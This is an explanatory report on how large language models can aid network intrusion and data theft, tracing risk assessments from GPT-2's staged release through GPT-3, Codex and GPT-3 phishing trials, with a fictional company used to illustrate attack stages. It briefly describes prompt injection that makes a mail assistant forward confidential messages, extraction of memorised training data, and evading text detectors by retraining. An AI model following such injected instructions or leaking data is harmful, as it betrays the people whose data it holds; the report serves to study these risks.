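# Cyber-attack and data-theft risks from large language models, from GPT-2 to 2026

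## How network attacks and data theft work, and where a language model can take part

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which lets it write, answer questions and produce computer code. People who break into computer networks can use all of these abilities. Concern about this dates back to GPT-2, which the company OpenAI announced in 2019, and it became more pressing in 2025, when models began to carry out much of the work of real attacks themselves. According to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter in the annual review of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work. It therefore helps to know how a break-in works without a model.

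### The stages of an attack

Security specialists divide an intrusion into stages. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin uses seven, while the American non-profit MITRE has a more detailed catalogue, ATT&CK, with 14 "tactics". These run from reconnaissance to exfiltration (moving stolen data out of the victim's systems) and impact. Six stages are enough to follow a theft: researching the target, getting in, gaining privileges, moving through the network, collecting the data and taking it out.

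Brackwell, a fictional mail-order company with 300 employees, keeps the names, addresses and order histories of 400,000 customers in one database. A criminal group wants to copy the database and threaten to publish it unless the company pays.

The group first reads about Brackwell to learn who works in its accounts department, which suppliers write to them, and what software the company exposes to the internet. This takes little skill but hours of searching for each target, and gangs gave the job to junior members, or skipped it and sent everybody the same crude message. Attackers already use AI for some of this research. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, analysed more than 12,000 instances of attempted AI use in cyberattacks, including attempts to look up published software flaws, a target's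 infrastructure and the staff of target organisations.

The group can first get in in several ways. It can send phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. A foreign gang once needed somebody with good business English to write them. The group can also use a vulnerability, a flaw in Brackwell's software, but a programmer then has to produce an exploit, a working way to abuse the flaw. A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day, and finding one can take months of expert research. Finally, the group can buy a working password from other criminals, which a language model can do little to help with. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) assumes such a purchase in its data-breach scenario.

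A successful phishing message might give attackers control of a clerk's account that cannot open the customer database. Someone then has to search for a carelessly stored password or a badly configured system that gives them administrator rights. This used to require an experienced intruder who knew what neglected networks tend to look like.

Moving from the clerk's computer to the database server mostly involves making decisions. For hours or days, the intruder reads the result of each step before choosing the next, while avoiding detection by the company's monitoring. Staying hidden takes its own skills, and in mid-2026 MITRE's catalogue listed 47 techniques for evading defences, compared with nine for exfiltrating data.

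To collect the data, the group has to search again, this time through thousands of folders, and needs people who can read the victim's language and recognise what is worth money. Taking the data out without the transfer standing out requires some programming, and the extortion letter requires more writing. Rodriguez and colleagues found attackers using AI at this stage too, to pick out sensitive documents in large stores of data and to automate the removal of mail from compromised accounts.

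Real intrusions are less orderly. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers may reorder, repeat or skip tactics, and that a method that worked for one move between machines often works for the next. But the list describes the work involved roughly correctly, and few groups could do all of it. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the expensive stages, such as finding flaws, developing exploits and sophisticated deception, limited complex attacks to well-resourced actors. They see the main danger from advanced AI as a drastic fall in those costs.

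### Writer, programmer, agent

A model can take three roles in the Brackwell theft. In the first, it drafts the phishing message and the extortion letter in whatever language the group needs, and summarizes what the group has read about the accounts department, while a person does everything else. In the second, it writes or repairs the programs used to break in and exfiltrate data, while a person runs them and reports any errors back to the model.

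A model working as an agent uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, and reads the result of each before choosing the next. The software around the model, called scaffolding, gives it tools, memory and a division of labour. The ability to act this way matters most in the middle of the attack. Gaining privileges and moving through the network consist largely of small decisions, which the intruder has to make if the model only drafts text or code.

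People vary in how much of the work they hand to a model. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, the authorised imitation of an attack to find a network's weak points. They distinguish four levels of use: help with a single step, delegation of a subtask, joint decisions, and delegation of the whole goal. Of the 159 respondents who used models, 60 mainly delegated the whole goal, though 46 of those 60 still had to step in to some degree. Only about 9% relied mainly on a chat window. Such surveys don't cover criminals, but many of the same tools are available to them.

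### Stealing with a model and stealing from one

The group that robs Brackwell uses a model to take data from someone else's systems. Data can also come out of a model or an assistant itself, without anyone having to break into the network.

Suppose that Brackwell trains a customer-service model on its old correspondence. Models memorise some passages from their training data and can later reproduce them, so a stranger might obtain a customer's address by talking to the model. Or suppose that Brackwell gives an assistant access to its employees' mailboxes. An outsider could attack it by prompt injection, sending a message with hidden instructions that the assistant follows as if an employee had given them. The assistant then sends confidential mail to the outsider.

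The six stages describe the database theft well but fit memorisation poorly, because a leak from training data involves no stolen account and no movement between machines. The research literature also treats the two separately. All seven types of attack in the framework of Rodriguez and colleagues, including phishing and malware, target a victim's systems, and a defence against them may do nothing to stop a model leaking what it has memorised.

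### Attackers, uplift and dual use

A threat actor is a person or group that attacks computer systems. Murray and colleagues use a five-step scale of operational capacity (OC), from OC1, amateur attempts by hobbyists, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They place data theft and extortion at OC2, and espionage against state targets at OC5. Specialists call the best-resourced groups, many of them state-backed, advanced persistent threats.

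Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than without one. A model can make each attack more likely to succeed, let the attacker launch more attacks, or let them compromise larger and better-defended victims. Murray and colleagues estimate these effects separately. The Brackwell group might gain only in volume, by sending messages of the same quality to ten times as many companies. That would still be uplift, although no single message would look more dangerous than before.

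How much a model appears to help an attacker depends on the baseline. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, observe that most AI companies' safety frameworks compare a new model with models already available, instead of with an attacker who has no AI. Each new model may then seem to add little risk even as the total risk grows. An attacker with no AI seems the better baseline for tracking risk over several years, though a company deciding whether to release a particular model has some reason to ask what that release would add.

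Murray and colleagues estimated how much AI increases risk in nine scenarios. They used language models to simulate experts for all nine and human experts for one. In seven scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more. These estimates are structured guesses, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

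Almost every skill used in the Brackwell attack is dual use, meaning that it serves both defenders and attackers. Brackwell's own technicians search for flaws to repair them, and a penetration tester goes through the same stages as an attacker, but with permission. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that attackers were also using agent software that its makers had designed for authorised exercises. A model's provider therefore cannot tell from a request for help with a flaw what the person asking intends, so it is hard to refuse attackers without also refusing defenders.

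### Capability, attempt and harm

The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *risk*, defines risk as typically a function of the harm an event would do and the likelihood that it occurs. Murray and colleagues split this into four factors for cyberattacks:

expected yearly damage = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

An example with invented figures shows how the factors combine. Suppose 50 groups each attack 20 companies like Brackwell in a year, for a total of 1,000 attempts. A theft needs all six stages to succeed. Five of them succeed 80% of the time, but gaining privileges succeeds only 10% of the time. The chance of a complete theft is then 0.8⁵ × 0.1, or about 3.3%, so the groups complete about 33 thefts. At $300,000 each, these cause nearly $10 million in damage a year.

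If attackers use a language model that makes first entry succeed every time, thefts rise from 33 to 41. If the model instead raises the chance of gaining privileges from 10% to 20%, thefts double. If it improves no stage but lets each group attack 200 companies instead of 20, thefts rise tenfold. Rodriguez and colleagues call a stage that presents a serious hurdle a bottleneck, and they chose their tests to match such stages. This calculation is simplified, since it counts each stage as either a success or a failure and leaves out any response by the defenders.

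A test of what a model can do helps estimate the chance that an attack will succeed, but not how many people will try or how much harm a success will do to the victim. British reports from November 2026 show how far such measures can diverge. Early in the month, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, described a surge in the number of flaws that software makers were finding and fixing, while experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. On 24 November, Martin reported that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, none of which used a new kind of weakness. Neither the number of flaws found nor the number of attacks attempted is a measure of damage.

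### What each kind of evidence can show

Capture-the-flag tasks are self-contained security puzzles that a person or model solves by finding a hidden string. They are easy to repeat and score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, notes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) that even expert-level tasks test skills in isolation. A model may also have seen the answers to publicly available tasks in training, so Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 unpublished ones.

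Jackson and colleagues stress that a test score is a lower bound on a model's ability. Better scaffolding or more computing may bring out more, and in AISI's tests models kept improving up to the largest amount of computing it allowed. A model's failure on a puzzle is therefore weak evidence that it is safe. If it solves the puzzle, that is good evidence that it has the skill, but much weaker evidence that it could rob Brackwell.

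A cyber range, a simulated network on which a model has to carry out a whole attack, comes closer. One of AISI's ranges, a corporate network called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps that would take a human an estimated 20 hours. It had no active defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. For its newest range, described in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI did not plant a route in. It also switched off the provider's safeguards against misuse, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an openly available set of ranges, includes defences on the machines under attack. Its results varied widely between runs, which is a reason to distrust any single success or failure.

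Researchers need human participants to measure uplift, because tests in which a model works alone on puzzles or ranges don't show how much it helps people. An early trial at Meta, part of *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), gave 62 employees, half of them security experts, one hour of hacking tasks with a search engine and then one hour with the company's Llama 3 model as well. Because everyone worked without the model first and the tasks differed between the two hours, practice or an easier set of tasks could be mistaken for an effect of the model.

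Yu and colleagues ran a stronger trial in 2026. They matched 40 people in 20 pairs by experience, randomly gave one person in each pair access to a model, and gave everyone eight hours on identical copies of a network. Participants with the model scored an average of 65.95 points for the weaknesses they demonstrated, compared with 26.75 for those without it. Thirteen of the 20 participants with the model reached the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it, though the best single score came from someone working without the model. Fifteen participants with the model and two without it went beyond the targets they had permission to attack.

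The same model running by itself scored 76, above the average of either group, but never got into the internal network. One run is little evidence of how often such an agent would fail. The comparison between the pairs is more reliable, but it covered only one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, chosen partly because it seldom refused such work, and it used recruits on a laboratory network rather than criminals on a real one.

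Providers' misuse reports describe real attackers. A provider can see what people ask of the models on its own service, so it can report who tried what, and at which stage of an attack. It misses attackers who evade detection or who run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on their own machines. The 12,000 instances behind the work of Rodriguez and colleagues show that attackers tried to use AI, but not how many of the attacks succeeded or would have succeeded without it. Jackson and colleagues add that industry reports may overstate some threats to drive demand for products.

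Incident counts are the closest measure of harm because each incident has a victim. Brackwell will notice that its database is for sale, but it will probably never learn whether a person or a model wrote the message that fooled the clerk. Jackson and colleagues find little or no data on incidents in which attackers used AI. Counts of such incidents also rise when investigators start asking about AI, even if attackers behave as before.

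## 2019: GPT-2 and the first assessment of misuse

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. Given the opening lines of a news report, product review or story, the model continued the text in the same style. According to the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as the company's previous model.

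GPT-2 could sometimes stay coherent for a page or more. On subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable, but on technical or obscure subjects it could do badly. It repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. It could also translate, summarise and answer questions to a modest standard without training for those tasks. By July 2019 a code-completion tool, Deep TabNine, was using it to suggest the next piece of a program as a programmer typed, a much simpler task than writing a working exploit. In an attack like the one on Brackwell, GPT-2 could at most have drafted text for a person to check.

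OpenAI listed four malicious uses it could foresee: misleading news articles, online impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. Impersonation and phishing can help an attacker get into a network, but the company's main worry was disinformation, which doesn't require a break-in.

OpenAI therefore published only a small version of GPT-2 and held back the larger ones, along with the training data and training code. It called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but it expected few to do so at first, which would leave more time to discuss the consequences.

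### The staged release

In May the company replaced its refusal with what it called a staged release. It published increasingly large versions and studied the effects of each before releasing the next.

| 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
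| August | 774 million | First report on misuse, template agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | Stronger detector, updated report |

Older accounts give GPT-2's two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million parameters because OpenAI miscounted them at first. The AI news site Synced (2019) reported the final release on 5 November.

Between releases, OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the larger models under a legal agreement. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested how credible people found GPT-2's news stories. In an early test, a person picked out the better samples. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged these articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles.

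Kreps and McCain then removed the human selection. Software stripped out stray advertisements, and 200 people for each model size each read one story about a North Korean cargo ship and rated it. The average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant, and OpenAI cited the small gain as a reason to release the full model. These results are indirect evidence about phishing, because they measure whether readers believed a story, not whether they could be persuaded to give up a password.

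### Who might misuse it

The fullest account of the risk came from Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, a report by OpenAI staff and outside researchers. They sorted malicious actors into three tiers by skill and resources:

1. People with little skill and few resources, who may have an ideological motive or just be curious.
2. People with moderate programming skills who are able and willing to build a malicious product, such as a tool for web spam.
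3. Advanced persistent threats, which pursue long-term aims.

The researchers thought advanced persistent threats were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2. They also found these groups the hardest to observe, and wrote that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting them. They therefore focused their monitoring on the lower two tiers. They watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, and spoke to security experts and to policymakers in defence and intelligence.

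The researchers found discussion of misuse but no direct misuse. They attributed the discussion to February's press coverage, and it had declined by mid-May. Participants showed little understanding of machine learning, and only a few described explicit plans. Programmers had built interfaces that let GPT-2 post on Reddit and the chat service Discord, where many malicious groups organise, but the researchers saw little immediate risk of anyone turning these into a complete malicious tool.

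By November, Solaiman and colleagues had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, which rely on sending huge numbers of messages and succeed with very few. Nobody appeared to have written code or documentation for this. They concluded that threats from the lower tiers of attackers were "not as immediate as we previously thought".

That conclusion seems sound for amateurs who plan in public, but it is much less reliable for criminals who had a working tool and good reason to keep quiet. The researchers acknowledged that sophisticated gangs or states might be working on misuse undetected, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

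### Why spammers had little use for it

Solaiman and colleagues attributed the lack of activity to how difficult it still was to make a model produce convincing template messages consistently "without significant human oversight". If half of GPT-2's drafts were usable, as on its best subjects, a spammer who wanted 1,000 different messages would need someone to read about 2,000 drafts. Writing one message by hand and sending it 1,000 times would take far less work.

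Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, reached a similar view of Grover, a model his group had built to write and detect fake news. Zellers argued in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that propaganda has to stay on message to be useful, and that attackers would need extensive human labour to steer either Grover or GPT-2.

This obstacle depended on the state of the technology, and Solaiman and colleagues did not expect it to last. They thought the difficulty created an incentive for somebody to offer a public service that produced synthetic text at scale. They compared this to LOIC, a program that let unskilled people help flood a website with traffic, and to an app for making deepfakes. Both had easy interfaces that put an attack within reach of people who could not have built it themselves. They called such a service a substantial threat but said its timing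 was hard to predict. A website called Talk to Transformer already let anyone try the released versions of GPT-2 without programming. The researchers expected such tools to narrow the gap between weak and strong attackers but not close it.

The comparison with LOIC is about as close as the report comes to discussing attacks on computer systems. Solaiman and colleagues did not assess whether GPT-2 could find a vulnerability, write malware or help an intruder move through a network. They took the term "advanced persistent threat" from network security but applied it mostly to groups that might spread propaganda. These priorities were reasonable for a model that struggled with technical subjects. But the reassuring findings of 2019 are therefore evidence only about writing messages, not about the later stages of an attack. OpenAI's list of feared uses also left out theft of data from the model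 itself, although researchers later extracted passages of training data from GPT-2.

### Detecting machine-written text

The main technical defence studied in 2019 was automatic detection of machine-written text. A detector can learn the statistical traces a model leaves when it chooses among probable next words.

OpenAI's first detector used only the frequency of words and pairs of words. Half the test texts were written by humans, so guessing would score 50%. The detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest GPT-2 and 74% for the largest. When the researchers limited GPT-2 to the 40 most likely words at each step, accuracy rose to 97% and 93%. A detector's accuracy therefore depended heavily on settings that an attacker could choose.

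For the November release, OpenAI built a stronger detector from RoBERTa, a language model not designed to generate text. It recognised the output of the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. It was less accurate on short texts, passing 90% only at around 70 words, and a phishing message may be shorter than that. Detectors trained on the output of small models also did poorly on text from larger ones, and Solaiman and colleagues inferred that detection would get harder as models grew.

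An attacker could also evade detection by retraining the model. When the researchers trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of an unchanged early detector fell to 76%. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, another of OpenAI's partners, retrained GPT-2 on extremist writings and found that Grover then missed most of its output. But Grover almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so an investigator would have grounds to suspect a network of accounts even if Grover flagged only 1% or 2% of its posts. This helps detect a propaganda campaign with thousands of posts, but is of little use against a single email.

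Even 95% accuracy is too low for a detector that acts without human review. OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be between 99.9% and 99.99% accurate. If a mail provider handles a million messages a day, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that classifies 95% of each kind correctly would flag 9,500 machine-written messages but also 49,500 human-written ones, so about five in six of its alarms would be false. At 99.9%, it would flag 9,990 machine-written messages and only 990 human-written ones.

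Even when a detector correctly identified machine-written text, that would be only weak evidence of fraud, since honest people also use language models to write and many fraudsters write their own messages. Solaiman and colleagues recommended combining detection with human judgement and with metadata, such as the number of accounts behind one internet address or the time someone took to write a post. These signals do not depend on how well the text is written, and platforms already used them against human spammers.

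### Replication and the case for staging

Critics attacked OpenAI's decision from the start, and some suspected a publicity stunt. In February 2019 the digital-rights group EFF complained that the company had published a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment, and had shown the full model to journalists while keeping it from academics. It also rejected OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure", which in computer security means keeping a flaw secret until the software's maker has repaired it. No maker could repair society's exposure to convincing fake text, so waiting would not remove the danger.

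Others defended the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce, at a time when people relied more than ever on social media for the truth.

Other groups soon reproduced GPT-2, which put the policy to a practical test. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five of them. That month, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released their own 1.5-billion-parameter version in *OpenGPT-2*. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling had done the work. They adapted the code for Grover, rebuilt the training data by following links that Reddit users had voted up, and used cloud computing worth about $50,000. On most of the standard tests they ran, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

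Anyone could therefore download a model of this size about six months after the announcement, two and a half months before OpenAI released its own. A state could have afforded to train one much sooner. Solaiman and colleagues themselves expected staged release to affect mainly low- and mid-tier attackers. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had also trained a version, decided not to publish it, explaining in *Addendum* that even an imperfect copy might reduce the computing someone needed to train a stronger model.

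MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported Cohen's further objection that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for spotting their own output. Zellers had made the same argument for releasing Grover. OpenAI's later results weakened this argument, since a detector built on RoBERTa consistently beat one built on a GPT-2 of equivalent size. Detector builders still needed machine-written text to train on. OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples for each model and setting in May, but those samples could not show what an attacker's retrained version would produce.

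OpenAI conceded much of the point about replication. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy once the method and the smaller models were public. By November, other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field one complete example of a staged release. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work and had to create them where none existed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chip maker Nvidia, thought a staged release was of little use for a model so easily copied but might be valuable as a precedent. The precedent mattered again in 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to a model that could find and exploit serious software flaws. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* draws this parallel.

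It is impossible to tell from the record whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI saw no serious attempt to misuse the versions it had released, but this could equally be because the precaution worked or because the model was too weak to be worth misusing. In 2025 OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, disagreed. He replied that the company had released the model in stages and shared what it learned, and that many security experts had thanked it for its caution.

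In a 2024 essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), Clark argued that harms forecast from a good understanding of the technology do eventually arrive, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting their timing, scale and severity. By then, the smallest GPT-2 could be trained from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20, according to Willison (2024) in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*.

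## 2020 to 2022: GPT-3, Codex and the limits of unreliable output

GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2. It wrote more convincingly, but the change in how users could give it tasks mattered more for misuse. Users who wanted GPT-2 to produce one kind of text reliably usually had to train it further, as OpenAI did with the Amazon reviews. Such training typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). With GPT-3, a user could describe the task in the prompt (the text that the model continues) and add examples, typically 10 to 100. The model then followed the pattern without any change to its parameters.

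The examples helped, though sometimes only a little. On a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. On some other tests, such as judging whether one statement follows from another, it did poorly even with examples.

This removed a technical obstacle for a group like the one that robs Brackwell. Under the old method, a gang that wanted fake invoices one week and fake bank warnings the next would have needed two sets of examples and someone who could train a model on each. Now it needed only someone who could write a few examples.

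### A service that OpenAI could watch

From June 2020, OpenAI ran GPT-3 on its own computers instead of publishing the model as it had GPT-2. Approved customers could send it text over the internet and receive a continuation, through an interface called an API. OpenAI gave three reasons: the service would bring in money, most organisations could not afford to run so large a model themselves, and the company could respond to misuse. It could cut off a customer who used the service for spam, deception or harassment, but it could not recall a model it had published.

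The service began as a private trial. Customers who wanted to launch a product had to pass a review of how risky it was, who would use it and how freely they could use it. OpenAI considered a product especially open to misuse if it let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt. It thought human checks, filters and limits on length made a product safer.

GPT-3 was also much harder to copy than GPT-2. Brown and colleagues used roughly 100 times as much computing to train it, so two students with $50,000 could not have built a replica. But OpenAI's controls applied only to its own service. In *Turing in a Box*, Lim, Tan and colleagues (2021) reported that approval for OpenAI's trial took between five days and six months, while other companies offered instant access to text generators without verifying new users' email addresses.

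### The misuse analysis of 2020

In a short assessment of deliberate misuse, Brown and colleagues listed misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays and pretexting, which means inventing a false identity or story to win somebody's trust. Many of these depend on people who can write well, so Brown and colleagues expected a good text generator to make them easier and more effective. All the listed uses consist of writing. As in 2019, the assessment did not cover whether the model could find a software flaw or help an intruder inside a network.

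The researchers divided attackers by skill and resources, as the GPT-2 report had. To follow the weaker groups, they monitored forums and chat groups where members discussed misinformation, malware and computer fraud. After the initial surge of discussion about GPT-2's release, they saw fewer experiments and no successful deployments. They concluded that the threat from these groups was not immediate, but that much more reliable models could change this.

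Advanced persistent threat groups do not usually discuss their operations openly, so the researchers asked professional threat analysts about them. Since GPT-2, the analysts had seen "no discernible difference" in the operations that might benefit from a language model. They thought such models might not be worth a large investment, because nobody had convincingly shown that they produced much better text than existing methods, and techniques for controlling their output were immature.

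Both findings describe attackers who did not yet have GPT-3, since the paper appeared before OpenAI opened its service. The analysts' finding is also only weak evidence that nobody was using a model, because a state agency might have replaced some of its writers with GPT-2 and kept sending much the same messages.

Brown and colleagues' economic argument has held up better than their observations. Phishing is popular with every kind of attacker because it costs little, takes little effort and often works, and a language model would probably make it cheaper still. But attackers also prefer methods that are easy to use and reliable. A language model's output varies from one run to the next, and they judged that developers could limit this variation but could not get consistent results without human feedback.

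### Reading 10,000 messages to find 100

Brown and colleagues illustrated the problem with a bot that spreads disinformation on social media. If 99% of its posts are reliable and 1% are incoherent, the bot may save a lot of labour. But a person still has to filter the posts, which limits how far the operation can grow.

The same arithmetic applies to email. Suppose the Brackwell group has GPT-3 write 10,000 different messages, and 1 in 100 is incoherent. To find the roughly 100 bad messages, somebody has to read all 10,000, which takes about 83 hours at 30 seconds each. With a somewhat better model that writes 1 bad message in 1,000, there are only about 10 to find, but the reading takes just as long until the attacker trusts the model enough to stop checking.

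Generating the text is cheap by comparison. Lim and colleagues gave a price of 6 cents per 1,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes), so 10,000 messages of 250 tokens each would cost $150.

The bottleneck matters more when a bad message can do the attacker more harm. In a mass mailing, a bad message does almost none. If one coherent message in 200 persuades somebody to give up a password, the group can expect 50 passwords from 10,000 messages if all are good and 49.5 if 100 of them are bad, so 83 hours of reading would gain it half a password. A single strange post can do far more damage to a propaganda account that is supposed to belong to a real person, as can a garbled email to a finance director, who may warn the whole company. The argument about reliability is therefore strong for disinformation and carefully targeted phishing, but weak for bulk phishing.

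Review can also be worth paying for. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, modelled a propagandist who can either pay people to write short social media posts or pay them to check a model's drafts. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are usable, and *α* how many times faster a person can check a draft than write a post. Leaving out the small cost of running the model, the machine is cheaper when:

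α × p > 1

If a propagandist pays a worker $5 an hour to write 10 posts an hour, each post costs 50 cents. If the worker instead checks drafts from a language model, and can check five times as fast as they write, each draft costs 10 cents to check. A usable post then costs 20 cents if half the drafts are usable. If only a tenth are usable, it costs $1, which is more than paying the worker to write it.

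Musser had little evidence for the true values. The wages and workloads came mostly from press reports on Russian propaganda operations, and the range for *α*, between 2 and 10, was based partly on studies of programmers using code-completion tools. Across 10,000 random combinations of these values, the model became worthwhile on average once about 25% of its drafts were usable. When 75% were usable, it cut the cost of writing by more than two-thirds.

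The 25% threshold is compatible with the 99% in Brown and colleagues' example. A model that is right a quarter of the time may make each worker more productive, but the operation still needs workers even if the model is right 99% of the time. Musser also assumes that the propagandist needs many different posts, and leaves out the cost of running fake accounts, which may exceed the cost of writing. The calculation does not cover phishing.

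Brown and colleagues suspected that researchers would eventually develop models "sufficiently consistent and steerable" to interest malicious actors more, though they gave no date. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting threat actors who appeared to be using several AI models for purposes including phishing, according to IT Brew (2025).

### Codex and the barrier to malware

Codex, which OpenAI described in 2021, shifted the focus from writing messages to writing programs. OpenAI trained it on 159 gigabytes of Python code from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. A version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types.

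In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex on 164 short programming problems they wrote by hand, some comparable to simple job-interview questions. Codex solved 28.8% at the first attempt and GPT-3 solved none. GPT-J, a smaller model that anyone could download, solved 11.4%, so by 2021 people could already get better programming help than GPT-3's without OpenAI monitoring them.

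Unreliable code is easier to deal with than unreliable prose, because a computer can run code and check the result, whereas the only equivalent check for a phishing email is to send it. Chen and colleagues gave a further-trained version of Codex 100 attempts at each problem. For 77.5% of the problems, at least one attempt passed all the tests. When the researchers instead picked the attempt the model had rated most probable, without running the tests, they got a correct answer for 44.5%. Automatic testing therefore raised the share of problems solved by 33 percentage points, without anybody reading the code.

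The security assessment was more thorough than the one for GPT-3, because Chen and colleagues tried the model on several tasks that matter to attackers:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Writing complete malicious programs | Not proficient |
| Writing parts of larger programs | Able to write some, such as a routine that encrypts the files in a folder |
| Finding vulnerabilities | Worse than even basic scanning tools that already existed |
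| Writing pretexts for phishing | No advantage over ordinary language models |

Codex was good at routine code that an experienced programmer can write with little thought, such as code that encrypts files, which is used in both ransomware and ordinary privacy software. Codex had trouble when a description involved a long chain of operations, and complete malware tends to need such a chain.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the Codex models of 2021 did "not materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development", but they expected more powerful successors to bring advances. They expected sufficiently capable models to excel at finding flaws that depend on context, such as a web page that shows a customer somebody else's orders. Existing scanners tend to miss such flaws because they match code against fixed rules. A better model might also keep changing a malicious program's form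 without changing its function, making it harder for antivirus software to detect by comparing it with earlier samples. Chen and colleagues thought that limiting use and monitoring for abuse could manage this risk in the near term, but might not keep pace with more capable models.

A search of online forums found enthusiasm for models that write code but no mention of using them for malware. The enthusiasm was mainly for freely available models, whose users no provider can monitor.

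Two outside assessments broadly agreed with OpenAI's. *Codex Exposed*, by the security company Trend Micro, examined whether Codex was reliable enough to generate code as needed and run unsupervised. It concluded that anyone automating a repeated task this way would need a system to check every output and discard the meaningless ones. Building one would be expensive for attackers and legitimate users alike, and older methods might do the job more easily. Marcus Botacin, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, later found that models like GPT-3 had trouble producing a complete malicious program from a full description but could easily write the parts, and that some of the resulting variants evaded antivirus software. This result is more worrying than OpenAI's, although anyone who can divide a malicious program into parts and assemble them already knows a good deal about programming.

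Writing an exploit for a particular flaw is harder than writing routine code. At the end of 2021, *On the malicious use of large language models like GPT-3* (Fernick, 2021) still treated the question of whether language models could write such exploits as theoretical.

Codex could also help attackers by writing insecure code for other users. Chen and colleagues asked it for code that sets up encryption and examined about 30,000 samples. A significant share used clearly insecure settings, and larger versions of the model showed no consistent improvement. A company that copied such code into its software would have added a weakness that attackers could exploit, whether or not they used a model themselves.

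### Phishing experiments with GPT-3

In the best-known early test of GPT-3 on real recipients, Lim and colleagues, four security specialists at Singapore's government technology agency, examined whether people would click on a phishing link. They noted the GPT-3 paper's finding that people could tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones only about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

The team ran authorised exercises with three groups of targets. They prepared one set of emails by hand, as usual. For the other set, a commercial service that analyses people's personalities from their public profiles described the target, GPT-3 drafted the email, and a person selected and edited the drafts. Each set went to 25 targets in the first exercise, 117 in the second and 10 in the third. The team then tried to obtain login details from 17 people whom the first round of emails had shown to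 be susceptible, again using personalised emails drafted by GPT-3. They counted how many people only visited the phishing site and how many also submitted data there.

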